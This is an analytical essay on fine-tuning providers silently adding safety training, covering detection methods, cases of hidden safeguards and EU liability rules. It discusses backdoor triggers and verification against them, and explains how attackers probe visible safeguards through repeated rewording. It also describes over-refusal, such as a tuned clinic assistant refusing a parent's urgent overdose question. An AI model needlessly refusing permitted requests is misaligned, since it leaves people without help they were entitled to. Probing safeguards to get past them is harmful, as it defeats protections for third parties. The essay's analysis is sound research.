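The model's answers are the only thing the provider can't leave entirely unchanged, because the addition is meant to change them. But the provider can try to limit the change to harmful requests, which honest customers rarely send. Sending such requests as a test is also risky. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account over ten questions. An honest customer would therefore mostly look for a side effect, such as more refusals of legitimate requests.

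### Counting refusals

Suppose a customer wants to know whether an addition has raised the refusal rate on its legitimate prompts from 2% to 5%. It has two models, one trained with the addition and one without, and sends each the same number of prompts. The standard formula for the number needed is:

prompts per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models don't differ (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). With rates of 0.02 and 0.05, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 prompts per model. The customer would expect roughly 12 refusals from one model and 29 from the other.

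With only 100 prompts per model, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about one in five. Detecting a smaller rise in the refusal rate, from 2% to 3%, would take about 3,820 prompts per model. The customer can use fewer prompts by choosing ones that look risky but aren't, because the provider's addition is likely to affect those more. If the refusal rate on those prompts rises from 20% to 35%, about 135 per model are enough.

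These numbers account only for chance variation in the answers. Training also adds variation, as Fraser and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed. A customer who compared one model trained with the provider's addition to one trained without it could find a real difference that the addition did not cause, so the customer would need several training runs of each kind.

The harder problem is that the customer has no model trained without the addition to compare against. The original model is a poor substitute because fine-tuning changes refusals anyway. Suppose the original refuses 2% of the customer's prompts, the customer's data alone would lower that to 1%, and the provider's safety examples bring it back to 2%. A customer who compared the final model with the original would see no change, even though the addition had doubled the refusal rate. A customer could also wrongly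 attribute a change to the provider, since customer data with many cautious answers may make a model more cautious on its own.

The customer could instead train a similar open-weight model on the same data, once with safety examples and once without. If the open model starts refusing more even without them, the customer's data is a likely cause. This test can help find faults in the data, but it can't show how often the hosted model would have refused without the provider's additions. The two models started with different safety training, and the provider's exact training method is usually private.

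The customer can also run a control job that should change almost nothing, using the original model's own answers to ordinary prompts as training data. Since the model already gives these answers, a clear rise in refusals after training would suggest that the provider added safety examples. But safety examples that only preserve existing refusals would have little effect in such a job, and a provider is quite likely to use them.

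### Testing the model from outside

Researchers who study how to check a provider's work have often worried about providers that do less than the customer paid for. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) lets customers check whether the provider trained on their data at all. The customer copies about 0.5% of its examples, adds a trigger phrase to the end of each copied prompt and a signature phrase to the start of each answer, and mixes the copies into its file. In a job about recipes, the signature was "To create this signature dessert combine rich oils." After training, the customer sends about ten prompts containing the trigger and looks for the signature in the answers. A model that never trained on the file has almost no chance of producing it. The trigger resembles BackdoorAlign's secret prefix, except that the customer adds it instead of the provider.

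The test works on closed models. Zhang, Pal and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,500 examples per job, and the signature appeared every time. They put the probability of passing the test by guessing at about 10⁻⁴⁰. Task performance was similar with and without the planted examples. *vTune* (Zhang et al., 2024), a workshop version of the paper, gives a typical cost of $1 to $3.

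The test is too weak to establish the researchers' conclusion that OpenAI was performing the service as stated. They acknowledge that it doesn't verify the number of training steps or distinguish full fine-tuning from LoRA. It also wouldn't reveal extra data, since a provider that trained on the customer's whole file plus 1,000 safety examples could pass just as easily. Passing doesn't prove that the provider used the whole file, either. In one experiment, five planted examples were enough to teach the signature. A provider that trained on a random fifth of a file with 50 planted examples would include about ten of them, and might well pass.

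Statistical tests can also check whether a company is serving the model it claims to serve. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether answers from the service and from a trusted reference model, given the same prompts, come from the same distribution. It needs only the text of the answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a reference model on the customer's own machine. The test ranks the service's answer among the others by the probability the reference model assigns to it. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

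These tests could reveal the effect of added data if the customer had a reference model trained without that data, but fine-tuning customers normally don't have one. The customer could still use *Model Equality Testing* to detect later changes. It would save a set of answers when it received the model, collect new ones a few months later and compare them. This comparison wouldn't reveal anything the provider added before delivery, because the addition would have affected both sets of answers.

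### Checking the training itself

More direct methods check the training process, and they need the provider's cooperation. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask the company to give an auditor a transcript of the training: the data in order, the code, and checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor then looks for signs of memorization:

memorization of an example = average loss on held-out examples − loss on that example

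Memorization of an example is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. If the company claims to have used data that it skipped, the expected jump in memorization is missing. The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute.

Memorization tests can't find added data, because the auditor doesn't know which extra examples to look for. Instead, the auditor has to retrain a segment of the run from one checkpoint to the next and compare the resulting weights with the company's. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, by secretly adding data to one of 18 segments. Retraining exposed the addition even when it was only 5% extra data from a different source. That is close to the mixing ratio in the case with 250 added examples, though they tested pretraining, not fine-tuning.

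An auditor could still miss a modest addition confined to a few segments, because it might not retrain those segments. Safety examples mixed evenly through a job would be easier to detect, since every segment would contain some. Many fine-tuning jobs are also short enough to repeat in full. The main obstacle is that the auditor needs the model's weights, which the provider of a closed model won't give to customers but might give to an outside auditor that both sides trust. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance.

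*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for customers to check a fine-tuning job without seeing the weights. The system, AFTUNE, uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't tamper with what runs inside it. The provider divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. As it trains, it sends the customer hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit it to the model's state at the edges of each block. The customer then picks blocks for the trusted execution environment to recompute. If the data or the calculation in those blocks differs from what the two sides agreed, the results won't match the hashes.

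This would reveal added examples and should also reveal a KL penalty or any other change to the loss. In one analysis, a dishonest provider replaced 10% of the customer's data. Checking a random 20% of all blocks caught the replacement only 35.9% of the time, but checking 10% of the blocks where data enters the model caught it 97.8% of the time.

Whether a check finds the provider's additions depends on where the provider puts them. If the job with 250 added examples uses batches of 16, and each block covers eight steps, data enters in about 41 blocks. If the provider spreads the additions evenly, nearly every block contains some, and a single check would probably be enough. If it packs them all into two blocks, checking four at random finds any of them only about 19% of the time, so a cautious customer could check all 41.

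On a model with 14 billion parameters, AFTUNE made training 11% to 28% slower and required 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 examples. Recomputing one block took 30 seconds to two minutes, and several blocks can be recomputed at once. AFTUNE can also check the finished model's answers. This should expose a secret prefix, because the provider's calculation would start from a different input than the customer's.

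Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the weights. The problem has been the amount of computation required. Zhang, Pal and colleagues cite a system that needed 15 minutes for each training step on a model with about 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply such proofs to LoRA in *VeriLoRA*, but Jin and colleagues still consider the computation too demanding for practical use.

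Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, they say that proofs are feasible today for real jobs that train a small part of a model. Their proof shows that a model came from a public starting point, a declared training program and a dataset that the provider fixed in advance with a cryptographic commitment. The proof would fail if the provider trained on undeclared data. A closed service doesn't have a public starting point, so it would need a variation on this method.

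Commitments could be useful for disclosure because they fix the data without revealing it. A provider could tell the customer that it had added 250 private examples, commit to them, and prove that it had added nothing else. The customer could then verify the disclosure for each job without seeing the examples. But the customer can't use these proofs to detect additions if the provider refuses to produce one.

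### Writing the loss yourself

Some newer services let the customer write the training program. Tinker, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, has four basic commands: compute gradients, update the weights, generate text and save. The customer's own code chooses the examples, their order and the loss, while Tinker does the heavy computation. On its overview page, *Tinker*, the company promises "the exact computation you specified." A customer who wants safety examples therefore has to add them. The service offers only open-weight models, which range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). It trains them with LoRA and lets customers download the results.

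Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* describes how training works when customers write their own loss. Tinker's server runs the model on the customer's examples and sends back the logarithm of the probability of each token. The customer's computer calculates the loss and how much it would change if each of those numbers changed. It sends these results to the server, which uses them to compute the gradients for the weights. This takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss and up to three times as long. Fireworks AI, which also sells model training, describes the same arrangement.

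The provider could still make undisclosed additions, because the final calculations happen on its machines. The server could add the gradient of its own safety loss before updating the weights, and the numbers it returned for that step would look normal. It could also edit the weights when the customer saves them, or put a safety prompt before every request to the hosted model. There is no sign that Thinking Machines Lab does any of this, and it would contradict the company's promise.

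Tinker's customers can check for such additions much more easily than customers of a closed service can. They can download the learned LoRA correction, merge it into the public copy of the base model, and run the result on their own machines, without any prompt or filter on Tinker's servers.

The copy that Tinker runs on its platform is a separate file, which customers can't download, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker checkpoint*. But customers can use the version they do download as the reference model that the statistical tests require. If its answers and the hosted model's answers come from different distributions, something on the server differs.

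The customer can check the training by repeating part of it. It would download the weights from before and after the first few steps, run the same steps elsewhere from the same starting point, and compare the results. The first steps are the simplest to repeat because the program that updates the weights uses running averages of earlier gradients, and at the first step there are none. Small differences between machines are normal, so the customer would also need to measure how much two runs differ when nothing has been added.

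The customer could also train the whole model outside Tinker, which would provide the clean copy missing from the refusal test. Or the customer could search the weights for a planted trigger. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares a suspect model with its base model and about five clean fine-tunes, which can be for different tasks. It doesn't require running the suspect model.

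These checks are practical for a model with 4 billion parameters, which can run on a single graphics processor. A model with a trillion parameters needs many processors, and avoiding that expense is a main reason to use Tinker. A customer fine-tuning the large model could test the service on a small one, but would have to trust that Tinker treats both the same way.

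## Earlier cases of providers silently changing users' requests

No provider has been publicly confirmed to have silently added safety training to a customer's fine-tuning job. Outside researchers have tested OpenAI's service the most, and the evidence is mixed but suggests that OpenAI has not done this. When a researcher asked whether the service added examples or hidden system prompts, OpenAI replied that it trained on the customer's data without hidden modifications. In 2024, Eiras and colleagues tested whether the GPT-3.5 service had a safeguard against their disguised attacks. Ordinary task data did not make the model more harmful, but the disguised attacks did, as they had with open models. Those attacks would probably have failed if OpenAI had been adding safety examples in the same format as the customer's data. The main evidence that OpenAI may add safety training is that GPT-4o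 mini became safer after harmless fine-tuning in 2025 tests by Fraser and colleagues.

No provider is known to have changed a customer's fine-tuning job without fully telling them, but customers can see so little of a job that this doesn't prove much. Companies have, however, made such undisclosed changes to how their systems handle users' requests, and four of these cases give some idea of what would happen if a provider did the same with training.

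### DALL·E 2 and Gemini

In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL·E 2, its image generator, would produce more varied pictures of people. When a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter," OpenAI applied a new technique "at the system level." In its own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI did not explain the technique.

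By asking for pictures of people holding signs, users discovered that OpenAI was changing their prompts. Some of the signs showed words the users had not typed, such as "black" or "female." In a New Scientist report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, one person points out that readable text rarely appeared in generated images unless it was in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that the company modified prompts.

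OpenAI kept using the approach. Brookings, a US think tank, later tested a version of DALL·E that first expands the user's prompt into a longer description, and found what amounted to a "diversity filter" at that stage. Such a filter might change "a group of pedestrians" to "a diverse group of pedestrians."

Google had much more trouble with a similar aim. In early February 2024 it added an image generator to its Gemini app and tuned it to show a range of people. Users soon noticed that Gemini got the race of historical figures wrong, and the pictures spread widely. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google paused the generation of images of people on February 22. The next day, Raghavan (2024) apologized on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do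 better*.

Google attributed the problem to tuning that "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" and to the model becoming so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts (The Decoder, 2024). A provider that adds the same safety examples to every fine-tuning job risks both kinds of error. A rule that suits most customers fails where the context is different, as refusals would in a hate-speech classifier.

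Both companies could undo their changes quickly, OpenAI by no longer adding words to prompts and Google by switching off a feature. Anyone could also see the mistakes by looking at the pictures. Safety examples in a training file don't add any words to later prompts, so no trick like the one with the signs would expose them. The provider would have to retrain the model to remove their effect.

### ChatGPT's safety router

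On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route some ChatGPT conversations to a different model when a user showed signs of "acute distress." Users then found that OpenAI was switching models in more cases than it had announced. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's account, dates the discovery to September 27. Technical data from ChatGPT showed that some messages were going to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented.

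Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that the router existed, in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). He said OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics." The Decoder pointed out that this phrase covers far more than acute distress. OpenAI had given a general notice, but within four weeks it no longer described the company's practice.

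Many paying ChatGPT users were furious that their answers were coming from a different model than the one they had chosen, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one customer said the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" after the system had switched to GPT-5. The customer would accept GPT-5 but wanted to know which model was answering.

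OpenAI explained the router but did not withdraw it. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, which only helps users who already suspect a switch. Asking the model also wouldn't work for fine-tuning, because a tuned model has no reliable record of its own training data. The router acted on one message at a time and used a second model whose name users could find, whereas added training would affect every answer without involving a second model.

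### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said in its launch post that Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, would answer the flagged requests. It promised to tell users whenever this happened, which it said was in less than 5% of sessions.

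The launch post did not mention another safeguard, against using Fable 5 to develop cutting-edge AI models. Anthropic described it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety and abilities. The original wording, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), was that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user." Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by methods such as changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (which work like the persona vectors described earlier) or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of techniques that includes LoRA. A user could therefore get a deliberately weakened answer and think it was the best the model could do.

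Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share could be much higher within those organizations. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, Anthropic would be weakening 30% of their answers. They may well have sent more traffic than that, which would lower the percentage.

Readers of the system card noticed the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that open-source researchers objected, as did safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. The company reversed the policy the day after the launch, and a spokesperson apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did for the other subjects. Fortune (2026) reported that developers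 would get a reason with each flagged request.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement in a changelog entry dated June 11. Anthropic has used only visible switching since then. The help page for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, says that Anthropic runs safety checks on every request and intends any switch to be visible.

This case most resembles silent safety training, because the methods Anthropic listed included fine-tuning and it meant to change what customers got without their noticing. But the safeguard acted only on flagged requests, and Anthropic could replace it for everyone in a few days. A provider that had trained a hidden objective into thousands of customers' models would have to retrain each model separately, and each customer would have to test its new model before using it.

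### Whether secrecy makes a safeguard work better

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic made a serious argument for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model sooner with very few false positives.

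Suppose a classifier misses one in every 100 rewordings of a forbidden request. If the system announces each block, an attacker can keep rewording the request until no notice appears, which takes about 100 attempts on average. If the system quietly gives a worse answer instead, the attacker has to judge the quality of every answer to tell whether an attempt worked, and that is hard to do for a difficult research question.

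Secrecy would protect safety training much less, because safety training usually teaches the model to refuse, and anyone can see a refusal. A hostile customer can send the finished model a few harmful requests, check whether it refuses, and order another job with different data. Hiding that the provider added 250 examples wouldn't prevent this. Details such as BackdoorAlign's prefix are worth keeping secret, but the provider can do that and still disclose that it adds safety examples.

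Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible safeguard, but a visible false positive usually does less harm than a hidden one. As an invented example, suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens answers for 10 researchers, and each loses an eight-hour working day to bad advice. A visible safeguard wrongly flags 50 researchers, and each loses five minutes switching to another model. The hidden errors waste 80 hours and the visible ones about four. A company can accept many more false positives if users can recognize them.

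Providers can tell customers about a safeguard without letting them opt out, which some providers may worry they would do. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users about the classifiers but doesn't let them switch them off. Developers can choose only whether a flagged request fails or goes to another model, although Anthropic gives some vetted partners a version without certain safeguards. Amazon, by contrast, lets Nova Forge customers set the share of safety data to zero.

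Customers who object to a mandatory safeguard can leave, and some would probably move to open models that they can tune without safeguards. This is the best remaining argument for secrecy, since customers who never learn of the addition won't leave over it. But secrecy would also stop honest customers from leaving when they had good reasons to choose another supplier.

### What customers lose when they don't know

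Anthropic's own tests show how visible safeguards help people evaluate a model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. A customer who was notified when this happened could work out that the safeguards probably explained much of the gap, and could check how often its own work triggered them.

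Without the notices, the customer would see only the lower score. It might conclude that Fable 5 was worse at programming than it is, or spend time rewriting prompts that were fine. The 20.9% figure is more than four times the 5% limit that Anthropic gave for the average user's sessions, though the two figures measure different things. The average is a poor guide for a customer whose work resembles these coding tasks.

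Hidden changes can also have effects the provider didn't intend. According to the system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic noticed because it was monitoring the model and knew what it had changed. A user who ran into such a failure couldn't have told it from an ordinary bug.

Fine-tuning customers already have trouble finding out why a model failed OpenAI's checks, as in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, even though they have an error to report. If a provider silently added a training objective, customers would not get an error.

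A provider also loses trust if people find out that it changed requests secretly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" had strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopolistic behavior. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the company "anti-science." The safeguard affected a tiny share of requests, but it gave people a reason to distrust safety measures in general.

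It is hard to say how much such a loss of trust matters, because angry posts by prominent researchers don't show how many customers left. OpenAI didn't have to drop its DALL·E 2 additions after they were discovered. I can only speculate about why the cases differed, but users probably mind a hidden change more when it makes the product worse at what they asked for. If so, customers may object to silent safety training, which reduced accuracy on the customer's task in several of the experiments described earlier.

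### Whose consent matters

Stanford HAI calls fine-tuning services "fundamentally at odds" with the safeguards in the original models, and the resulting risk often falls on people other than the customer. In Qi and colleagues' example, a tutoring company unknowingly weakens its model's safeguards, and its students get the harmful answers. If someone uses a tuned model to write threats, the victim may never have heard of the company that tuned it. None of these people consented to weaker safeguards, so there is a good case for letting the provider add safety training whether or not the customer wants it.

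But this argument supports adding an objective without supporting hiding it. A restaurant owner can't waive hygiene rules on behalf of the diners, but does know what the rules are. The students would be just as well protected if the tutoring company knew about the added examples, and probably better, because the company could then test whether the examples worked. Similarly, someone in acute distress is poorly placed to decide which ChatGPT model should answer, so OpenAI had a reason for its router to switch models without asking first, but much less reason to leave the old model's name on the screen.

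The case for adding an objective without consent also depends on the provider's rule being good. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, which it acknowledged was broader than it would have liked. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the hidden limit on AI development would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Fine-tuning customers have made similar complaints about OpenAI's screening, as in *Fine-tuning blocked*.

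Exemptions can solve part of this problem. Anthropic planned to let selected biology researchers use Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, and a fine-tuning provider could do something similar for content moderators. But customers can apply for an exemption only if they know the rule exists.

Some of Anthropic's critics objected to the rule itself, not just the secrecy. Willison welcomed the switch to visible safeguards but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction on AI development entirely. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, which making the restriction visible did not change.

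The larger problem behind Howard's objection is that a provider can use the same methods for commercial ends. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. But its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the restriction also protected its business. Both motives may have been real, and outsiders can't tell how much each counted. A fine-tuning provider could likewise train customers' coding models to be less useful for building rival AI systems and call this a safety measure.

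Providers could introduce political aims in the same way. OpenAI and Google wanted their image generators to show a wider range of people. Many users would share that aim, but it is still a judgment about how to portray society, and another company could use hidden prompts or training to promote the opposite view. The risk is greater with training because it can influence answers on any subject for as long as the customer uses the model, and because a slight slant across thousands of text answers is much harder to spot than an image of a historical figure with the wrong race.

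Whatever the law requires, a provider could limit this risk by publishing a short list of the aims it may pursue in customers' jobs and stating which applied to each job. A forum operator could then see that the provider had added examples about weapons but none about politics, and an outside auditor could check that the statement was true.

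## Who is liable and what must be disclosed in the EU and the United States

Neither the EU nor the United States has a law written for providers that add their own objectives to customers' fine-tuning jobs. Liability and disclosure duties depend on general rules about AI models, defective products, personal data and deceptive business practices. Some of these rules are settled, but how they apply to an added objective is mostly inference, because no court appears to have ruled on the practice.

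An invented case shows how the rules might apply. In March 2027, a clinic launches an assistant that answers patients' messages at night. The clinic fine-tuned a hosted model on 5,000 answers written by its nurses, and the provider added 250 safety examples, some of which show the model refusing questions about taking large amounts of medication. A father writes that his daughter has swallowed ten of his heart tablets and asks how many are dangerous. The assistant replies that it can't discuss large doses and doesn't tell him to call an ambulance. He waits for the clinic to open, and the girl suffers a lasting injury. A model trained on the clinic's data alone would have told him to call emergency services.

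### What the AI Act requires providers to tell customers

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to give documentation to businesses that build AI systems on them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the documentation should include, such as the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, and the type, origin and selection of its training data. Companies must provide the documentation without being asked and keep it up to date.

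It is less clear whether the documentation must cover data that the provider added to one customer's copy. A description of only the original training data would leave out the examples that caused the refusal, and omitting them entirely is hard to reconcile with the duty. A general notice would probably be enough, since the Commission's list doesn't require the number of examples in each job. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the provider could probably keep the text of the examples private.

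Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. But companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. These include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Microsoft plans to keep running tuned versions of them until October 2027. The duties may therefore apply in full to those models for only about two months.

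The European Commission is unlikely to start with fines. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

### Who counts as the modifier

A business that changes a general-purpose model can become its provider under the AI Act and take on a provider's duties. The Act doesn't specify how large the change must be. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

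Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near that. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the clinic's model has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the clinic's examples average 300 tokens and the job runs for three epochs, it processes 4.5 million tokens and takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. The clinic would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

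Computation, however, is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples. In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), Hacker and Holweg propose combining the computation threshold with a check for new or increased risks. Their test would catch small but dangerous changes but create more work for small businesses, so they also suggest simpler compliance rules for those businesses. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

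The threshold applies to businesses other than the original provider, so it matters who counts as having made the change. In a footnote, the European Commission says this should be assessed case by case, but suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when fine-tuning happens through an online service. Under the guidelines, further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, doesn't create a new model. If the AI company counts as having made the change because it controls the weights, the clinic's copy is still the AI company's model, and the company must keep its documentation current. If the model is one of the most capable, the company must also keep assessing and reducing its systemic risks.

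The clinic could still count as the modifier, because it chose the data and ordered the job. But a provider that adds 250 examples of its own does more than the customer ordered. Adding an objective therefore strengthens the case for treating the provider as a modifier, though no regulator has said so.

### Changes to a high-risk system

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which would include the clinic's assistant if it were meant to triage emergency patients or were a medical device that needed an outside assessment. The clinic would then have to manage the system's risks, document its training data and show that it met the Act's requirements. It would also need a written agreement with the AI company on the information needed to do this. This is probably the Act's best basis for demanding disclosure for each fine-tuning job, because the clinic can't document training data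 it doesn't know about.

None of this would apply in March 2027, because the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act to delay the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include emergency triage, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's existing medical device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

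Once the rules apply, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. This means a change made after the system is on the market that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Safety data added before the clinic launches its assistant is part of the original system, but adding it when the provider retrains the model a year later could be a substantial modification.

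*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists fine-tuning on different data and altering safeguards among the changes that may affect a system's compliance. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning, was among the companies that contributed to the project. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject when the paper came out.

An AI company that retrained the clinic's model without telling the clinic could become legally responsible for the whole assistant, because a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider. The clinic can plan for a change and include it in the original assessment only if it knows about it. The risk to the company is an inference from the Act's wording, but it gives the company a practical reason to announce such changes.

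### Product liability in the EU

The injured girl would rely on a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, while older rules still cover earlier products. Member states must write the Directive into national law by the same date. The base model may be older, but the copy tuned for the clinic is new, so a court would probably apply the new rules to both the copy and the assistant.

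A manufacturer can be liable under the Directive even if it wasn't careless. The girl has to prove that she was injured, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Software counts as a product even if the company runs it on its own servers, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. A medical assistant that responds to a question about a poisoned child with only a refusal seems likely to be defective. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so telling the clinic about the safety data wouldn't defeat the girl's claim.

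The AI company could argue that the harm came from information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian publisher Krone, that bad health advice didn't make a printed newspaper defective. The comparison is weak because an assistant is software that produces a different answer for each patient, but courts haven't yet settled how to distinguish information from the behavior of software.

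If the assistant is defective, the clinic is probably liable as its manufacturer, because it developed the assistant and offers it under its own name. The AI company is probably liable as the maker of a defective component. A court can order either to pay full compensation.

The AI company has several possible defenses, but most of them look weak:

- A component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. Here it came from the AI company's own examples. If the clinic had reviewed and approved those examples, the company could argue that they had become part of the clinic's instructions.
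- A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the product went on the market. This defense isn't available for software within the manufacturer's control, and a company that hosts a model and can update it has that control.
- A manufacturer isn't liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Researchers have published evidence since 2023 that safety examples can cause needless refusals, so this would be hard to prove.
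- A manufacturer isn't liable if the defect resulted from complying with the law. The AI Act may require a company to reduce risks, but it doesn't require these 250 examples.

Product Law Perspective (2026) describes the exception for software as a limit on the third defense, but in the Directive's text it limits only the second.

Because the AI company runs the fine-tuning, it also can't easily claim that the clinic turned the model into a new product and is solely responsible for it. The rule on modified products covers substantial modifications made outside the original manufacturer's control, and the Directive counts changes that the manufacturer authorizes others to make as within its control.

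### Proving where the refusal came from

The girl has a good chance of uncovering the added examples. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the AI company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the girl shows that the defect or link is likely.

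The clinic has fewer rights to evidence. Under the Directive, a defendant can ask for evidence that the injured person holds, but doesn't get access to another company's records. If the girl sued only the clinic, the clinic would have to rely on national court procedure or its contract to find out what the AI company had added.

Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the base model so that the parties can trace a harmful answer to either the original model or the customization. If the AI company added its own objective to the fine-tuning, this comparison would make the clinic's data seem wrongly at fault, because the base model would answer the father's question well and the tuned model would refuse. A fair test needs a model trained on the clinic's data alone, which only the AI company can make.

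Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, so it doesn't cover the clinic's own losses. If the clinic has paid the girl, it can try to recover the money from the AI company under national law. Their contract may limit what they owe each other, but it can't reduce what either owes the girl.

The Directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules. For now, a patient who lost only money because of a wrongful refusal would have to rely on other national or EU laws.

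### Patient data and the clinic's instructions

If the clinic's 5,000 answers contain patients' personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The clinic is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the AI company is normally its processor, which may use the data only on the clinic's documented instructions. If the company decides for itself why and how to use the data, the law treats it as a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis, which is especially hard to establish for health data.

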